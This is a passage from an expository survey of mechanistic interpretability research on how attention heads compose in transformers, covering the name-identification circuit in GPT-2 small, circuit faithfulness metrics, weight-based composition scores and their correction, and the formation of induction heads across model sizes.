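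(The S stands for the subject of the second clause, "John".)

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names, so no name repeated. To test whether one head directly affected another, they replaced the first head's output with its output on the altered sentence and let the change reach only the chosen queries, keys or values of the second head. They froze all the other heads at their original outputs so the change could not travel through a third head. They recomputed the MLPs, so a "direct" connection in this circuit may pass through them.

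The name movers were the first heads found, because their outputs directly raised the score of "Mary". These heads copy whatever name they attend to, so the next question was why they attend to "Mary" and not "John". Patching their queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. With all four patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This is Q-composition, because the S-inhibition heads write at "to", where the name movers form their queries.

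The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and read what earlier heads have written there. Patching their values identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, so this step is mainly V-composition. A few other heads also affected the S-inhibition heads through the keys, but no head had a significant effect through the queries.

The induction heads find "went" through K-composition, as in a two-layer model. Wang and colleagues patched the induction heads' keys at "went" and identified two previous-token heads. They also looked for heads that affected the induction heads' queries, which the pointer-arithmetic version of induction would require, but found no significant effect.

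The model therefore completes this sentence with a chain of heads that uses all three kinds of composition. The chain runs from previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 (counting from zero) through induction heads in layers 5 and 6 and S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 to name movers in layers 9 and 10. A two-layer model has too few layers for a chain this long.

What passes along the chain is mostly a location, not a name. The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both had changed. The resulting logit difference was approximately

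$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}},$$

where $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Reversing the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer "John".

How the model represents the position is less clear. Adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference, so Wang and colleagues expect the signal to depend on the distance between the two occurrences of "John". *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which uses the circuit to test another method, describes the signal as encoding whether the repeated name came before or after the other name.

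In the name circuit, the model uses the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", not to predict "went", although the two main heads behave as usual on repeated random tokens. A researcher who knew the mechanism from a small model would recognise the heads and how they find their target, but would probably be wrong about what they contribute.

### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers classed eight of these as backup name movers, using an arbitrary threshold for the size of their effect. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, while the other four attended to both names equally or favoured "John".

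The negative name movers changed too, lowering the score of "Mary" less than before. One of them, head 7 in layer 10, began to raise it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists this head as a copy-suppression head, following later work by McDougall and colleagues. Such heads lower the score of a word in the text that earlier heads are promoting. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", such a head has less to suppress, so some of the apparent repair may need no special backup mechanism. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

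If removing a head causes only a small drop in performance, the head may have done little, or other heads may have replaced it. Singh and colleagues saw the same ambiguity in their two-layer models, where seven induction heads could replace the strongest one.

### Three tests of the circuit

Because of such backups, Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. All three use mean ablation, with averages computed over the sentences that contain three unrelated names.

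- **Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit works as well as the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the whole model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. If the model has a spare route that the circuit lacks, their scores will separate.
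- **Minimality** asks whether every head in the circuit contributes something. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads to remove so that removing this one as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The circuit passed the easier versions of the completeness test, in which Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time. They then searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually could not explain them.

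Faithfulness alone was a weak test. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative name movers and the less clear-cut members of other classes, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the two did about equally badly in the search for damaging removals.

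Knowing the circuit did help predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit.

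### Why V-composition matters here and not in the two-layer model

K-composition dominated in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, but in GPT-2 small it supplies only one step of the name circuit, and the later steps depend on V- and Q-composition. This difference might mean that larger models compose in more varied ways, as Elhage and colleagues had guessed.

The two results are not directly comparable, though. Elhage and colleagues averaged over ordinary text, where few sentences require the model to choose between two names, while Wang and colleagues looked only at sentences that do. V-composition could be essential to such sentences in a small model too and still barely change its average loss. The task also matters, since Singh and colleagues found V-composition in a two-layer model trained to match characters with labels. To find out how much size matters, researchers would have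 to run the same test on the same text in both models.

The comparison shows that a finding about one kind of behaviour in a small model does not always hold for another kind. K-composition between previous-token heads and induction heads carried over to GPT-2 small, but the finding that virtual heads contribute little did not. The task does not determine the circuit either, since Adhikari's one-layer model solved a symbolic version without any composition.

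### A narrow set of sentences

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and about 20 common words for places and objects. Each name or word is a single token. A circuit found using these sentences explains what the model does on them, but its heads may do other things on other text. For example, most of the name movers of all three kinds also affect predictions on repeated random tokens.

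Even these sentences may not all use the same circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence that GPT-2 small completed correctly. The circuits fell cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. In the example sentence, "John" comes second, so the induction heads attend to the next word, "went". If "John" came first, they would attend to "and" instead. The template made no clear difference within either group. The published circuit is therefore partly an average of two related circuits. In Pythia, the wording of the sentence mattered more than the order of the names.

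### What the ablation method does to the score

The circuit's 87% also depends on how the researchers measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method:

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Patch from single sentences instead of using averages | Lower |
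| Ablate at every position, not only where the circuit says a head is inactive | Lower |
| Average over more sentences for the replacement values | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the most direct test is to ablate all other connections at those positions. The median score on this test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang and colleagues had seen this score, they would have been much less confident in their circuit and might have included different connections.

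The circuit matched the model on average but often did not match it on individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme percentages can easily occur when the whole model's logit difference is close to zero, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but the wide middle range is less easily explained this way.

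Circuit scores still have meaning despite these results. Miller and colleagues argue that each ablation method tests the circuit on a different task. With mean ablation, the replacement values still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the name. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but a score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which one they tested.

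Miller and colleagues supported this answer with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits were therefore known. In one of them, a connection carried only information about position. Zero ablation destroyed that information, so the connection counted as part of the circuit. Patching from another text preserved it, because positions are the same in every text, so the connection did not count. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make errors on these models, but all three found the circuits perfectly once the methods and the reference circuits used the same kind of ablation.

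### Mistakes that the circuit does not explain

A circuit can match a model's average score without capturing why the model makes mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the name circuit separately on sentences that GPT-2 small gets right and on the fewer than 1% that it gets wrong. With mean ablation, the circuit scored 0.956 on their measure of faithfulness and made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right. It reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors, answering the rest correctly. With patching, its faithfulness fell to 0.644, but it reproduced 40.6% of the errors.

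Part of this gap might come from close calls, where any small change to the model could change its answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap remained for the name task. The gap also appears in circuits found by automatic methods and in a model without MLPs. Circuits from three automatic methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors with mean ablation. In a four-layer attention-only model that completes Python documentation, an eight-head circuit matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers but only 35.8% of its errors. One automatic method found a circuit without this gap in that model, but the circuit matched only about two thirds of the choices of either kind.

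Most of the GPT-2 small errors that the circuit failed to reproduce came from heads it had left out. Zhang and colleagues restored some of these heads, each at particular positions, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Adding random heads in the same arrangement reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. The larger circuit has 63 more combinations of head and position, so it loses much of the original's simplicity.

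The restored heads worked largely through connections that Wang and colleagues had already described. Information about the object in the sentence, such as a bone or a drink, changed what the S-inhibition heads sent to the name movers' queries. Patching only this change into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly explained errors. When the researchers replaced the information from the object with that from the word "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137. They don't know which property of the object matters.

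A second route was through the name movers' keys. Wang and colleagues had not searched for composition there because they thought that the right name comes early in the sentence and its keys probably hold little information about the task. Zhang and colleagues found that five first-layer heads, with help from later MLPs, change the keys at that name. Patching in these keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. K-composition therefore also affects the last step of the circuit, at least in some of the sentences the model gets wrong.

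## Measuring composition from the weights

Patching shows how heads interact on the sentences researchers choose to test. A model's weights are the same whatever the text, so comparing the weights of two heads can show whether one could affect the other on any input, without running the model. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to measure this, and used it to draw the best-known picture of composition in a two-layer model. They later corrected the picture, and other researchers have found the score hard to use in larger models.

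### The composition score

Let $W_1$ be the earlier head's OV matrix, which determines what it writes, and let $W_2$ be a matrix through which the later head reads. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\|W_2 W_1\|_F}{\|W_2\|_F\,\|W_1\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes, the product is zero. Dividing by the norms stops a head from scoring highly just because its weights are large. The choice of $W_2$ determines which kind of composition the score measures:

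| Kind of composition | $W_2$ |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | the later head's QK matrix, transposed |
| K-composition | the later head's QK matrix |
| V-composition | the later head's OV matrix |

The hand-built induction head is a simple test case for the composition scores. The residual stream has nine dimensions, and the induction head's keys read exactly the three that the previous-token head writes. The K-composition score is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. The Q- and V-composition scores are zero because the induction head's queries and values read only the token block. Increasing the match strength $\beta$ sharpens the head's attention but leaves all three scores unchanged.

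### What unrelated heads would score

Two heads that have nothing to do with each other still get a positive score. To calculate it, we can use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into parts that each read one direction and write one direction:

$$W_1 = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^T, \qquad W_2 = \sum_k t_k\, a_k b_k^T.$$

Part $i$ of $W_1$ reads the direction $v_i$ and writes the direction $u_i$ with strength $s_i$. Part $k$ of $W_2$ reads $b_k$ with strength $t_k$. Within each matrix, the directions read are at right angles to one another, as are the directions written, so the square of the score works out as

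$$\text{score}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,k} s_i^2\, t_k^2\, (b_k^T u_i)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2\, \sum_k t_k^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of $(b_k^T u_i)^2$, the squared overlap between a direction that one head writes and a direction that the other reads. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a unit vector's squared overlaps with any $d$ perpendicular directions sum to 1, so its average squared overlap with a random direction is $1/d$. The score for unrelated heads is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, whatever the strengths. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, this is 0.036.

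Elhage and colleagues subtracted this chance level, which they estimated from random matrices of the same shapes. Without the subtraction, every pair of heads would seem to compose a little, and heads in narrow models would seem to compose more than heads in wide ones. With 256 dimensions, the chance level is 0.063.

Two heads can score 1 only if each puts all its weight on a single direction and the two directions coincide. If one head writes to 64 directions with equal strength, and a later head reads from the same 64 directions with equal strength, their score is only $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. A score only slightly above chance may therefore reflect a large overlap.

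### One previous-token head and several induction heads

In the original diagram of the two-layer model, only one first-layer head composed noticeably with the second layer. It attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two places back. Several second-layer heads read its output through their keys, and these were the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues saw no significant Q- or V-composition. They concluded that most of the other heads acted roughly like a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

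A high K-composition score does not show that a head performs induction. The score measures how much the later head reads, but not what it does with it. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and consider three matrices that could connect the current token to the record of a preceding one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

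The first makes the head attend where the tokens match, the second makes it attend where they differ, and the third makes it avoid matches. All three have the same norm.

Eigenvalues can distinguish them. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative if the vector is reversed. The first matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1, the second 1 and −1, and the third −1 and −1. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has many complex eigenvalues and about as many negative as positive ones.

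Elhage and colleagues applied this test to two matrices for each head, both expanded so that their rows and columns stand for tokens. One matrix describes matching, through the connection from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys, and the other describes copying, through the induction head's OV circuit. When they plotted the two results, all the induction heads were in the corner where both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues.

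The test adds evidence that the K-composition score alone could not provide, even though these heads were first noticed for their high K-composition. A large product need not have positive eigenvalues, and high K-composition does not require the OV circuit to copy. However, the eigenvalues only summarize the matrix. For example, $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but the second token lowers its own score.

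### The correction

After publication, Elhage and colleagues found that a bug had affected the diagram. The full OV and QK matrices are large but have low rank, so the team had written software that multiplied their smaller factors in whichever order was cheapest. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves its trace and its nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so the shortcut is safe for those. The software also used it for the Frobenius norm, where it is wrong. A two-by-two example shows the problem:

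$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $AB$ is zero, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has a norm of 1.

For K-composition, the intended quantity was

$$\|W_Q^{(2)T} W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)}\|_F,$$

but one of the two versions that the software actually computed was

$$\|W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} W_Q^{(2)T}\|_F.$$

The second quantity is large when the later head's queries look for the information that the earlier head supplies to its keys. An induction head does this when it compares the current token with a record of an earlier one. The bug therefore made the connection between the previous-token head and the induction heads stand out and hid other kinds of composition. The diagram looked simple partly because the software accidentally measured something close to induction.

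In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall, mainly between two of the induction heads and the head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had already seen such heads in other two-layer models, where these heads presumably let induction heads match more than one token.

The correction did not affect the eigenvalue test or the experiment that removed the virtual heads, so the claim about V-composition still has separate support. That experiment did not test Q-composition, so the claim about Q-composition has no separate support. Elhage and colleagues also said that most pairs of heads scored well below random matrices, but this remark accompanied the faulty diagram and may not apply to the true scores.

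The two-layer model is still the simplest language model known to form induction heads by composition, but it can no longer be described as mostly one head feeding several others. The causal scrubbing experiment on another two-layer model also found the standard account too simple.

Induction may not be the only circuit that spans both layers. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) reported signs of a second one in a two-layer attention-only model. This circuit seems to predict multigrams, common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them. The researchers estimated how much information each head's weights held about the simpler sequences that a one-layer model can predict. In both layers, this information began to fall relative to the information about ordinary text around the time previous-token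 heads formed. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that heads in different layers had begun to coordinate on longer sequences, though the evidence is less direct than a patching experiment would be.

### Strong directions hide weak ones

The composition score has a weakness that would remain even without the bug. Suppose an earlier head in a three-dimensional residual stream has the OV matrix

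$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An earlier head writes strongly in one direction, weakly in a second and not at all in a third. Three later heads each read a different one of these directions. The heads that read the first two directions both read something the earlier head writes, but their composition scores differ by a factor of ten.

| Direction that the later head reads | Does the earlier head write it? | Score | Score after rescaling |
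|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 0.995 | 0.707 |
| Second | Yes | 0.0995 | 0.707 |
| Third | No | 0 | 0 |

The chance level in three dimensions is 0.58, so the second head scores far below chance even though everything it reads lies within the space the earlier head writes to.

The last column shows the same heads with their weights rescaled. We shrink the first direction of the residual stream to a tenth of its size and make each later head read that direction ten times as strongly. Every product $W_2 W_1$ stays the same, so the heads pass on the same information, but two of the scores change. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) raise this as one objection to the composition score in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They also found that the score changes substantially when researchers first apply a common simplification to a model's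 weights.

Giving more weight to strong directions is partly justified. If a head writes ten times as strongly in one direction as in another, a later head that reads the first direction may well receive ten times as much. But the signal also depends on what the earlier head reads from the text, which cannot be determined from its OV matrix alone. The strongest direction might carry something that hardly varies, and the information that matters might be in a weak one.

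### Splitting heads into components

This seems to happen in GPT-2 small. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) started with pairs of heads that path patching had already linked in the name-identification circuit, and found that their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random pairs.

Merullo and colleagues then used the singular value decomposition to split each head into its 64 parts and scored each part separately. For one part of an earlier head, which writes the direction $u_i$, the score becomes

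$$\frac{\|W_2 u_i\|}{\|W_2\|_F}.$$

The strength $s_i$ has cancelled out, so a weak part can score as highly as a strong one. In the three-dimensional example, the part that writes the second direction would score 1 with the head that reads it.

The scores became much clearer. In the name-identification circuit, S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries to steer them away from a particular name. One or two parts of each S-inhibition head stood out. In composition with a name mover in layer 9, one part of head 6 in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. The value connection from a duplicate-token head to the S-inhibition heads also depended mainly on two parts. Merullo and colleagues call such a narrow path between heads a communication channel.

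They found no such channel for K-composition. When they scored the parts of a previous-token head against an induction head's keys, none stood out. One likely reason is that a signal to avoid the first or second name needs only one dimension, whereas an induction head has to recognise any of some 50,000 tokens, which probably takes many. If so, this method is least suited to finding K-composition, the kind of composition that small models show best.

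To test whether the channels mattered, Merullo and colleagues changed them and measured how much more the name mover attended to the right name than to the wrong one. In the intact model, the difference was about 0.7. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head generally reduced it by 7% to 14%, though for one of the four heads the removal had little effect. When they kept only the highest-scoring part of each head, the difference was still about 0.3. When they kept only the part that each head writes most strongly, it fell to 0.04, so the strongest part was a poor guide to what these heads passed to the name mover.

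They also controlled the signal directly by replacing the output of an S-inhibition head with a vector along its channel, so that nothing in the vector came from the sentence. Pushing the vector one way made the name mover head avoid the first name, and pushing it the other way made the head avoid the second. This supports the earlier finding by Wang, Variengien and colleagues that S-inhibition heads mostly send a position rather than a name.

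Interventions of this kind can mislead by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use. As a check, Merullo and colleagues swapped only the channel's contents between nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' scores, compared with −8% for a baseline from earlier work. However, it changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases, whereas using a direction that other researchers had optimised for this task changed it in 45.1%. The channel is therefore an important route, but probably not the only one.

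### A channel that runs out of room

Merullo and colleagues then used the channel to explain a different weakness of GPT-2 small. In their laundry list task, one sentence names some objects to buy, and the next gives the order in which to buy them but leaves out the last object, which the model has to supply. The second sentence has a different order and wording, so the model cannot solve the task just by copying a sequence with induction heads. GPT-2 small was right 64% of the time with three objects, and did worse as the lists got longer.

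If the S-inhibition heads signal which positions the name mover should avoid, a longer list requires more distinct signals. With more than two objects, changing one head's channel could direct the name mover only to the first or the last. Changing three heads' channels together could also direct it to the objects in between. The researchers tried a grid of settings for these three channels and recorded which object the name mover attended to most. Each object had its own region of the three-dimensional space, but the regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

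For each list, they then set the channels to a region that matched the position of the right answer. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

The intervention shows that the channel can direct the name mover and that the channel's limited capacity is a plausible reason for some of the errors. It used the position of the right answer, so the model could not solve the task this way by itself. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also did worse on longer lists, although their accuracy fell more slowly. Merullo and colleagues did not examine whether those models use the same mechanism.

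### Comparing directions alone

Yamagiwa and colleagues ignored the strengths and compared the space of directions that an earlier head can write, given by its output matrix, with the space that a later head's queries, keys or values can read. In GPT-2 small, each is a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream.

To measure the overlap, they first find the two closest directions, one from each space, and the angle between them. They then find the next closest pair at right angles to the first, and continue until they have $m$ angles, where $m$ is the dimension of each space. Their measure, the projection kernel, is the sum

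$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i.$$

If the two spaces share some directions and are otherwise at right angles, the projection kernel is the number of shared dimensions. For GPT-2 small, it ranges from 0 to 64. For random spaces, it averages $64^2/768$, or 5.33, and the researchers' approximation gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. If all the strengths in both matrices were equal, the projection kernel would be $64^2$ times the square of the composition score.

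In a two-layer attention-only model, this measure gave a cleaner picture of K-composition than the composition score did. Only two pairs of heads had a large overlap, and they connected the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs, and it was relatively high for many other pairs.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures agreed well across all pairs of heads in different layers, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, however, the correlation was between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from the selection, because a pair that ranks low on one measure can enter the group only by ranking high on the other. But researchers who search weights for circuits look mostly at the top-ranked pairs, where the choice of measure largely determines what they find.

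Yamagiwa and colleagues used the name-identification circuit as a benchmark to compare the measures. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and scored each ranking by how well it put heads with a known role near the top, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Measure | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| GPT-2 small | Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
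| BLOOM-560M | Projection kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 |
| BLOOM-560M | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Projection kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 |

In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads had a known role, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.25. The composition score was no better than this for queries and values. The projection kernel did better in all but one comparison in the table, but its best results were still far from perfect. In this test, a high-ranking pair outside the name-identification circuit counts as an error, although it may belong to a circuit that nobody has described yet.

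The projection kernel was weakest for values. Among its 20 highest-ranking value connections in GPT-2 small, only one joined two heads with known roles. Merullo and colleagues had found that the value connection in this circuit used only two of a head's 64 parts. Sharing two directions adds at most 2 to a measure that runs to 64, so broader overlaps can easily outrank a narrow channel. Comparing whole spaces may therefore suit K-composition in induction heads, while splitting heads into parts suits narrow signals. But the projection kernel also ranked the query connection from an S-inhibition head to a name mover among its top 20, so the division isn't strict.

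Both repairs are difficult to apply to recent models. Many of these use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so a head has no single fixed QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues could not calculate their Q- and K-composition scores for such models. The projection kernel avoids this problem by treating queries and keys separately, but it assumes that every head has its own keys and values, and in many recent models several heads share them. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not test any model with more than a billion parameters.

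### Composition scores during training

Weights also make it possible to look for a connection before it has any visible effect. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked composition scores while training a two-layer attention-only language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into stages using a measure of how many small changes to the weights leave the loss the same:

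| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |

The future previous-token heads and induction heads began to compose in the second stage, thousands of steps before the induction heads formed. The future induction heads' K-composition scores with other first-layer heads fell in later stages. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place before any measurable change in attention patterns or outputs. Their conclusion may be slightly too strong, because they also report a small rise in attention to the previous token among some first-layer heads during the second stage.

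This order matches the mathematical model of induction with three numbers, where attention to the preceding item also develops last. The scores may therefore explain why in-context learning appears so suddenly in this model even though its parts develop gradually. Hoogland and colleagues chose the circuit's heads by their composition scores, so the early timing of the rise in these scores is more informative than the rise itself.

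Merullo and colleagues tested a channel's effect during training more directly. In Pythia-160m, an open model with saved checkpoints, an S-inhibition head also relied mainly on one part. Adding that part from the finished model to earlier checkpoints strengthened the signal to avoid a name, and subtracting it weakened the signal. The later head could therefore make some use of the channel before the earlier head had fully learned to write to it.

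### From possible connections to actual ones

The weights of two heads show what one could pass to the other on any input. Whether it does so on real text depends on which positions the first head attends to, what information is there, and what the layers in between add or cancel. The composition score and the projection kernel don't include these factors, since both leave out attention patterns and MLPs.

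Weights alone can give a misleading picture of how heads compose. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had some of the largest overlaps with later heads, especially through the later heads' keys. Judged by its weights, it looks like a hub that spreads information through the model. But when they ran the model, the head attended almost entirely to the current position, so it moves very little information between positions. Later heads could get much of what it provides directly from the residual stream. They leave open how much the head contributes beyond what the stream already carries.

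The S-inhibition heads are a more encouraging case. Merullo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on web text and found that these heads were most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating itself. After a comma, for example, they attended to items already in the list. This fits the role that the weights and the name task had suggested, but the weights could not have shown where the heads would be active.

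Merullo and colleagues also used the weights to look for a connection that nobody had described. Head 3 in layer 8 had one part that scored very highly with the queries and keys of the name mover in layer 9, so they examined what it did. On web text, it often attended to words that could plausibly come next. They tested it on 84 pairs of short texts such as "I see the pork. I am eating" and "I see the pork. I am drinking". It attended much more to "pork" after "eating" than after "drinking".

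This suggested that head 3 passes the name mover information about which earlier words are relevant. To test this, they added the high-scoring part's output to the residual stream and measured whether the name mover attended more to the words head 3 had attended to. On average it did, but only slightly, and the effect varied between texts. One difficulty was that head 3 attends to the last word of a phrase such as "the corridor", while the name mover would have to start copying at "the". Analyzing the weights had identified two heads that could communicate and the part that connects them, but the experiment did not establish what the connection does.

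## Comparisons across model sizes and architectures

A detailed account of two heads in GPT-2 small describes only that model. Even models with the same architecture and training data can have the same kind of head in different positions, because the architecture doesn't distinguish between heads in the same layer. Trott identifies five axes along which the models' mechanisms can still correspond. The table gives an example claim for each axis and shows how well such claims hold for induction heads and the previous-token heads they read from.

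| Axis | Example of a claim | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Heads in both models do the same job | Copying repeated text carries over, but its importance changes with size |
| Development | The heads form after a similar amount of training | Well, at least within a family of models |
| Position | The heads sit at a similar depth | Loosely at best |
| Relation | The heads read from the same kinds of earlier heads | Well, with additions in other designs |
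| Configuration | The heads occupy the same region of weight space | Hardly tested, and doubtful |

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two mechanisms must agree to count as the same. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case, and disagreement can be informative if it follows from a known difference between the models.

One objection is that automatic tools may soon find the circuits in each new model, reducing the need to generalise. Trott replies that researchers would still need to describe how those circuits resemble one another. Choosing which models to study is a harder problem. Companies and research groups release models for their own purposes, so the available ones are not a representative sample of those that could exist. Few come with saved checkpoints, and even fewer with several training runs from different starting weights.

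### When the heads form

Olsson and colleagues made the first large comparison, following 34 models through training. These included small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and six larger models ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The rest were small models trained on a different dataset, and models with blended keys and their controls.

In the models with more than one layer, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved abruptly within the same short stretch of training. During that stretch, the loss, which otherwise falls more and more slowly, briefly fell faster and left a visible bump in its curve. Before the change, the models predicted the 500th token less than 0.15 nats (the usual unit for prediction error) better than the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token about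 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

The gap in prediction quality between tokens 50 and 500 was nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict every token better, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, so the gap does not reflect it. The measure therefore works well for detecting the change within one model but poorly for comparing models.

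The change came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although the paper also gives 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Models trained only on books also went through it. The evidence is much coarser for the larger models, because Olsson and colleagues saved their checkpoints at doubling intervals. For the four smallest of the six larger models, checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only the one at 4.3 billion lies within the 2.5 to 5 billion range. Two changes that happen between the same pair of checkpoints may still be many tokens apart.

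The coincidence in timing also doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may first learn to compose layers at this point. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that change, and some of the improvement could come from the others.

Trott tested previous-token heads more systematically in Pythia, using models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and nine training runs of each. The models read sentences from a set of English stories, and each head's score for a sentence of $n$ tokens was its average attention to the preceding token:

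$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}.$$

In models of all four sizes, the highest-scoring head began to attend selectively to the preceding token after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every run explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between two runs was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores.

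These correlations are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. In addition, 12 of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, so the study has little detail about what happened just afterwards. The agreement between runs is still useful because earlier comparisons mostly relied on one run of each model.

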